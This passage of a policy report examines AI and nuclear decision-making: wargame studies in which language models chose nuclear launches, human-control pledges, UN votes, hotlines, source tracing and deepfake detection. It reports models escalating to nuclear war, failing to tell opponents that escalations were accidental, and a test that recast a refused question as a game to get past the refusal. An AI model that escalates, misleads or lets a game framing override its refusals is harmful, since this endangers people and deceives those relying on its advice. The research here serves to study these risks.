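| Touchent | One move, with no possible retaliation | Launched in 100% of English runs, even when already winning |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a real country | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

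The same model can therefore look restrained or extremely aggressive, partly because Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count answers. The players in Payne's tournament took about 650 actions. He lists 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also ended every game with such an action, the total would be 70, or about 11%. The gap between the two studies is much smaller when results are counted per decision, but it does not disappear.

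Both studies found that models threaten nuclear war far more readily than they start it, and that their choices depend heavily on the situation. Jensen and colleagues think their models' rare use of nuclear weapons fits the taboo against it, but Payne found the taboo "no impediment" to escalation. One explanation for the difference is that a model giving a single answer loses nothing by choosing caution, whereas a cautious player in Payne's game loses territory turn after turn.

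Small changes in wording can also have large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. When the English prompt also told it to write all its analysis in English, the launch rate rose to 93%. When the prompt instead told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries stronger associations with their victims. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language, so changing the language is not a reliable safeguard.

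### What the rules reward

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) run their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows whether AI escalation comes from the model, the instructions or the rules of the game.

In several tests, the rules clearly contribute to models' decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In Payne's game, strategic nuclear war leads to mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn. A player who launches alone can win without suffering the retaliation that deters real leaders. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for models, 46 of 54 matches ended with a nuclear launch, and the player who launched won every time. A launch under such rules may show only that the model understands them.

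The models' reasoning supports this interpretation, because it drew on the rules of the game. GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric", and Claude justified bold action by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Nobody knows whether the models would make the same choices if they believed the crisis was real. Several of them refused when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he presented the question as a game. The game framing weakens the results as a forecast, but it also shows how easily a user could get around a refusal.

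Some reports made stronger claims than the research supports. In AI Frontiers, Peter W. Singer describes as accurate the New York Post headline claim that AI models are "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". Payne's tournament and the tests by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues had no human players, so they cannot show that people would have been more restrained. Many of the US government employees in Lauren Sukin's survey experiment also made alarming choices in hypothetical crises, although the scenarios are too different for a direct comparison.

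The disagreement over validity is partly about what the games are for. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne says he wanted to know what the models decided and why. RUSI argues that refusing to use AI for this kind of analysis would also be risky, because strategists would have to rely on narrower evidence and smaller samples. War on the Rocks replies that wargames are valuable because they produce data about people. Human players bring professional habits, tacit beliefs and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers and cultures, which more games between models would not supply.

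Matlin (2026), in *Position*, is especially worried about games in which a language model also acts as the referee. The model can then decide both what a country attempts and what results, so a dramatic turn in its story becomes a fact that every player must respond to. He calls one form of this "escalation-through-adjudication". He would use such games to look for dangerous behaviour in models, but would not let them inform military plans without an auditable case that they are safe for that purpose. This is the most defensible use of the current evidence, which shows that a model can stop showing restraint when the framing changes but provides little basis for estimating the chance of nuclear war.

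### People and military AI in wargames

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a wargame that Keating took part in at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. He and a group of American political staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders in a confrontation over Taiwan. A Chinese defensive system that used AI had caused the crisis by firing on an American vessel. The human players had to decide what to do next, with the two countries close to all-out war.

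This is a more realistic role for AI than deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It also puts the leaders in a difficult position, because admitting a malfunction could look weak or sound like an excuse, while defending the shot would imply that the attack was deliberate. But Keating had agreed not to name or directly quote the other players, and one journalist's account of one session cannot show how leaders usually respond.

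Other games have examined how people use or respond to AI in a crisis. Hoover's archive describes Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, in which people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities decided how to use a new AI tool during a Taiwan crisis. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that in July 2026 members of Congress and their staff practised responding to AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

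### When a model only gives advice

No government has said that it lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said that humans will stay in control, though they include loosely worded statements. Singer thinks it very unlikely that a leader would consult AI about a nuclear strike, let alone follow its advice against their own judgement. If he is right, a test in which the model plays the president has little relevance to real policy.

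Slovic and Lin, among others, reply that AI can influence the decision without making it. A model might draft the list of options, summarise the intelligence or estimate how the rival will respond, and the leader might never know. Singer's argument about proud and confident leaders does not cover the staff officer who prepares the briefing. In the 2026 case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistake nearly led to a boarding even though no commander had chosen to follow its advice.

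No published experiment appears to have given such advice to officials with nuclear responsibilities, so how much it would change a nuclear decision is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's experiment on identifying aircraft with human or AI advice. The cadets' training appeared to make them more likely to use the advice appropriately, though the researchers could not prove that it was the cause. Deciding how much to trust an aircraft identification is also much simpler than judging a persuasive paragraph about a rival's intentions.

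### Tests with false information

The most useful test for information warfare would be to run a model through the same nuclear crisis with and without a forged report, and measure whether the forgery changed its advice. None of the nuclear studies described here did this, although several came close.

One of Payne's scenarios opens with intelligence that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours. Both players received this warning before either had made a move, so in effect it was a false alarm. In one game, Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence on the opponent, returned its forces to their starting positions and eventually won. In another, Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn. But by then GPT-5.2 had issued several final nuclear warnings, so Gemini was also reacting to real threats. Nobody can tell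 how much difference the opening warning made without a version of the scenario that leaves it out.

The accidents in Payne's games, which occurred in 18 of the 21, also misled players about their opponents' intentions. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions invited players to consider doing so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Models that behaved this way as advisers would do little to correct a misunderstanding between two governments.

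*Age of LLM* included an early-warning signal, but it never went off in a recorded match, so the game could not show how models respond to true or false alarms. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of military decisions, did not simulate uncertain information.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of how models handle false information, covers conventional battles. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real wars since 1945, then replaced some of the facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on the original scenarios. Its score fell to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing and to 0.48 when 40% was contradictory. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction instead of weighing the sources or becoming more cautious.

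That result is encouraging for a forger, because a planted report might not have to outweigh the true ones if the model simply picks a side. But three of the nine tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did the scoring, using checklists written by experts in military law. Li and colleagues also did not test how people would cope with the same contradictions, and so many facts were replaced that even a careful officer might have been unable to work out the truth. The models could not telephone a source or ask for another satellite image, which is how officials have usually exposed false reports.

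## Agreements, procedures and technical checks

A false claim has to get past several people and systems before it can lead to an attack, and governments can try to stop it at each point. The most widely accepted measure is a promise by most nuclear-armed states that a human will make the final decision on whether to launch. That promise helps little if the human already believes something false, so earlier checks matter a great deal.

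| Point in the chain | Main measures | Who has accepted them | Can outsiders verify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch order | Human control | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, in different words | No |
| Crisis between rivals | Hotlines, advance notice of missile launches | Several pairs of nuclear rivals | Each side can see whether the other answers |
| Intelligence report | Source tracing, testing, incident reports | Individual agencies, partly under US law | Only insiders and some legislators |
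| False image or recording | Provenance marks, detection software | Many companies; the EU and China have labelling laws | Anyone can check a mark that is still attached |
| Claim about a weapon | Declarations and inspections | Nearly every state for chemical weapons; no inspectors for biological ones | Yes, where inspectors have access |
| Propaganda | Rules on intervention and war propaganda | Most states in principle | Rarely, because operators hide who they work for |

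### Human control of nuclear launch

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control or agree on a way to check it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out what seven governments have said on the subject.

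| State | Public position | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024) and over all relevant weapons systems (2025) | No |
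| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions, and endorsed a 2024 summit document with wording close to Britain's and France's | Yes, through that document |
| Israel and North Korea | No known pledge | No |

Russia was slower than the other four long-recognised nuclear powers to make such a statement. In December 2024 it had opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they had no clear legal definition.

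In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This policy covers how a decision is carried out, but not the advice that precedes it. A Senate bill for 2027 would go further by banning the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee behind the bill also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI more generally.

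No outsider can verify any of these pledges. A state could show visitors a control room where two officers must each turn a key, but it could not prove that there is no other way to launch, and engineers can change software soon after the visit. The pledges still have some value because they make it harder for an official to propose automation openly, and they give other governments something to cite if a state abandons its position.

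### Votes at the United Nations

Mexico tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard through a UN General Assembly resolution. Adopted on 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice, though such resolutions do not bind governments. It directly addressed false information, mentioning hallucinations, misleading outputs and "induced distortions in decision-making environments".

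The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The Assembly's disarmament committee had earlier voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

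In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered jointly with Britain and the United States, the three governments complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They also repeated their commitment to human control, so they were not objecting to that principle. They may have been more reluctant to let other states oversee how they apply it.

Countries without nuclear weapons had mixed views too. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text might overstate the risk by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Egypt, which also voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear powers, which then "elected to turn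 their back".

A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5 on the same day. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare reports that the US delegation said it could lead towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

The next opportunity was the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It ended after four weeks and was the third review in a row to produce no agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Diplomats quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* said that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept, so AI does not seem to have been the obstacle. The most useful material on AI was in the national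 reports that the United States and Russia submitted beforehand, which contain the pledges in the table.

Later meetings have not brought the nuclear powers closer to a binding rule. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons produced a watered-down agreement that left open whether future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that on 4 December the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons. The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

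### When the human is misinformed

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot engage a target until a person has selected and authorised it. A human "on the loop" can only stop an action that the machine has started.

If a president orders a launch because of a false missile warning, a human has still made the decision, so the state has kept any pledge that covers only who decides. Having to approve the launch gives the president no new information about whether the warning is true. Promises to keep humans involved in "informing" decisions go further, but they do not solve the problem either, since an analyst and several commanders were involved in the Chinese ship case and still prepared to board the ship.

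Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He fears that software will give commanders options that leave out creative solutions, such as an unusual diplomatic offer. He proposes "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would prevent AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. These would not stop a person from acting on the software's bad advice. He also wants governments to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. No group of nuclear-armed states has agreed to any of these measures.

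Kimball's proposal to move away from plans for prompt retaliation addresses misinformation more directly, because it would give leaders time to check. Under an older practice they call "dual phenomenology", American warning officers look for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and then ground radars. This also protects against many false missile warnings, but it takes several minutes and cannot expose a forged recording of a rival's president.

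### Contacting the other side

A leader who doubts a warning can ask the rival about it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. The line was designed for written messages, which are easier to translate accurately than speech and harder to misunderstand.

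In 1987 the two countries also agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange routine notices around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 further notices under the New START treaty before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. In 2000 Washington and Moscow agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share missile-warning data, but they never opened it. The centre could have been especially useful for checking false alarms against the other side's data.

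Hotlines are less useful when a government does not answer or does not call. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later. India and Pakistan's agreement to notify each other of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles. Their military hotline worked better in May 2025, when a Pakistani general used it to arrange a ceasefire.

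The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, has proposed CATALINK, a system that would connect several governments at once. Each leader would have a simple device for sending short encrypted messages over several networks, so that the system could still work if the internet failed. The designers would publish the hardware and software plans so that rival governments could check them for backdoors. No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted CATALINK.

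The impostor who imitated Marco Rubio showed that faked voices are a problem for any channel that relies on recognising the speaker. Digital signatures avoid this problem. Each government creates two linked numbers, called keys, keeps one secret and gives the other to its counterpart in person before any crisis. A computer calculates a signature from the secret key and the text of a message, and the recipient checks it with the other key. If anyone changes a single character, the check fails. Each message also includes a time and serial number to stop an impostor from resending an old one.

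Someone who can imitate a president's voice perfectly still cannot produce the president's digital signature without the secret key. But a spy could steal the key, and a hurried leader might accept an ordinary call because the secure system is slow. Officials can reduce the second danger by agreeing in advance to treat every voice or video call as unconfirmed until they have called back on a known line.

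### Checking intelligence reports

Tracing sources would have been the easiest way to stop the report about the Chinese ship. US Intelligence Community Directive 206 already requires finished analysis to cite its sources. An agency could also attach the original record to every factual claim, label any passage that AI wrote, and keep AI-written text out of the databases that analysts search for evidence. Readers without clearance to see the original intercepts would still need someone with access to check the claims for them.

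Commanders could also require an independent second source, such as a photograph of the cargo, before sending armed personnel in response to an AI-assisted report. A real shipment would sometimes get through while officers waited for confirmation, so an agency might reserve the rule for operations against nuclear-armed states.

Testing can show how often a tool makes mistakes, but measuring rare mistakes requires very large tests. If a model gives no seriously wrong answers in 300 independent trials, its error rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At that rate, staff who asked 10,000 questions a week would receive about 100 seriously wrong answers. The trials would also have to resemble the real work, including records that an adversary had altered.

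In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that can waive internal requirements not set by law. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that models may not behave as their users intend. There is a reasonable case for some urgency, since staff without approved tools may use unapproved ones. But 30 days is little time to test a model on classified intelligence work, especially when safety standards already differ across the government.

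Congress has started to address that difference. Its defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The act also calls for records of the capabilities, limits, testing and data sources of each system that intelligence agencies commonly use, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The group praises the result, but it had lobbied for parts of the act.

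Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning. Rules written for weapons would then cover some of the software that only advises commanders. This would come closer than a ban on automated launch to addressing the risk that a person acts on wrong information.

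The public learned about the Chinese ship from anonymous sources, which is a poor way for other units to find out about a dangerous failure. A better model is the confidential scheme NASA has run since 1976, through which American pilots report their own mistakes. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A classified version for intelligence staff would let agencies look for patterns in errors without exposing secrets. It would miss errors that nobody noticed, and staff would use it only if they trusted that they would not be punished.

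### Provenance marks and detection software

A provenance mark records where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and several camera makers support, a camera or AI image generator calculates a short code from the file and signs it digitally. Editing programs can add signed records of later changes. Recipients can then check whether the file still matches the record. Other methods hide a pattern in the image or sound itself, where it is harder to remove by accident than a signed record.

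China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make their generators' output detectable as artificial, but exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A military propaganda unit can also run an open-weight model that adds no mark. Labelling technology is therefore mainly useful for proving that a genuine recording is genuine, rather than for exposing an enemy's forgery.

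The marks also get lost. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was artificial, in a description they had to open. A valid mark can also mislead. Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras in 2025 after a photographer found he could make it sign an image that had not come from a trusted camera. Signing a photograph of real bags of radioactive waste would not have stopped Russia from giving it a false caption in 2022.

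Detection software looks for traces of AI in files that have no mark. For a study published in March 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that people had shared online in 2024. Freely available detectors did far worse on these than on older laboratory tests. The best commercial detectors classified about 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings correctly. Chatbots are a poor substitute for this software. In January 2026 NewsGuard tested three chatbots on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora with the visible watermark removed, and the chatbots failed to recognise between 78% and 95% of the videos as artificial. Companies have since updated the generators and the detectors, so current rates may differ.

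Suppose an intelligence agency collects 1,000 videos during a crisis, of which 50 are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 78% of the real videos and 78% of the fake ones. It would catch 39 of the fakes but also flag 209 genuine videos, so only about 16% of the flagged videos would be fake. Analysts can use such a tool to decide what to examine first, but they should not rely on it alone to decide whether a video is real.

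### Inspecting weapons

Inspections reduce governments' need to rely on rumours about a rival's factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its 193 members to declare their chemical weapons and relevant industrial plants, and to let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. By July 2023, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. The system can miss undeclared weapons, as it did in Syria, and small quantities of poison for assassinations.

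A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. To guard against false accusations, the OPCW's governing council can block a frivolous request and consider making a state that abuses the right pay for the inspection. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, possibly because governments are unwilling to reveal the intelligence behind their suspicions or fear that an inspection that finds nothing will clear a guilty state.

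Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many do not, and the convention has no inspectors to check what they submit. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2022, members set up a working group to look for ways to strengthen the convention.

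In a speech to the UN in September 2025, President Trump proposed enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but did not explain how it would work. AI could plausibly compare scientific papers, trade records and satellite images to pick out laboratories whose purchases did not fit their stated work. Inspectors would still need to visit, because the records alone would not show whether the work was defensive. Without a right to inspect, members would have only unconfirmed suspicions generated by AI, which one government could use to accuse another.

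Trust would also be hard to achieve. Members would want to examine the software and its data in case the country that built it had biased the results. But a state that understood exactly what the software looked for could arrange its records to avoid detection.

AI is better suited to assisting inspectors who already have access. The IAEA, for example, has worked on software that reviews the large amount of video from its cameras at nuclear sites and picks out the moments an inspector should watch. The General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command also calls for research into AI for verifying disarmament. A few weeks before it passed, the United States voted against creating a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament because of its cost, although it said it shared the goal of better verification.

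### Why no treaty bans influence operations

International law forbids states to intervene in one another's internal and external affairs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion over matters a state has the right to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Hacking into an election authority to change the results would probably count as coercion. Most lawyers doubt that propaganda does, because voters can still reject it. A forged order or false missile warning is harder to classify, because the victim chooses freely but on the basis of invented facts. No court has settled whether this is coercion.

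The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty adopted in 1966, states that "any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law". Each member is responsible for passing and enforcing its own law. The United States has exempted itself where the rule would conflict with free speech, and China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia has ratified the treaty and criminalizes calls for a war of aggression, but its state media promoted the invasion of Ukraine.

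The laws of war permit a good deal of deception. An army may use a deepfake to mislead the enemy about where it will attack, which lawyers call a ruse. Faking a surrender in order to kill soldiers who lower their guard is perfidy, which is illegal. The law also prohibits threats of violence meant mainly to terrify civilians, which could include a false announcement that a chemical attack is coming.

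A 1936 League of Nations convention required countries that joined to stop radio broadcasts that incited war, or that harmed international understanding with statements the broadcaster knew or should have known were false. Nazi Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States did not join, and Britain and France withdrew in the 1980s.

A modern treaty would face the same disagreement over what to ban. Russia and China want rules on information that a government considers harmful, as their 2009 agreement with Central Asian states shows. Western governments fear such rules would justify censorship. Inspectors also could not count influence operations the way they count missiles, and the major powers have little incentive to give up a tool they use.

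Without a treaty, governments rely mainly on exposing operations and punishing individuals. In December 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, whom it linked to Storm-1516. The sanctions freeze any assets he has in the EU and bar him from travelling there, but they cannot stop him publishing from Russia.
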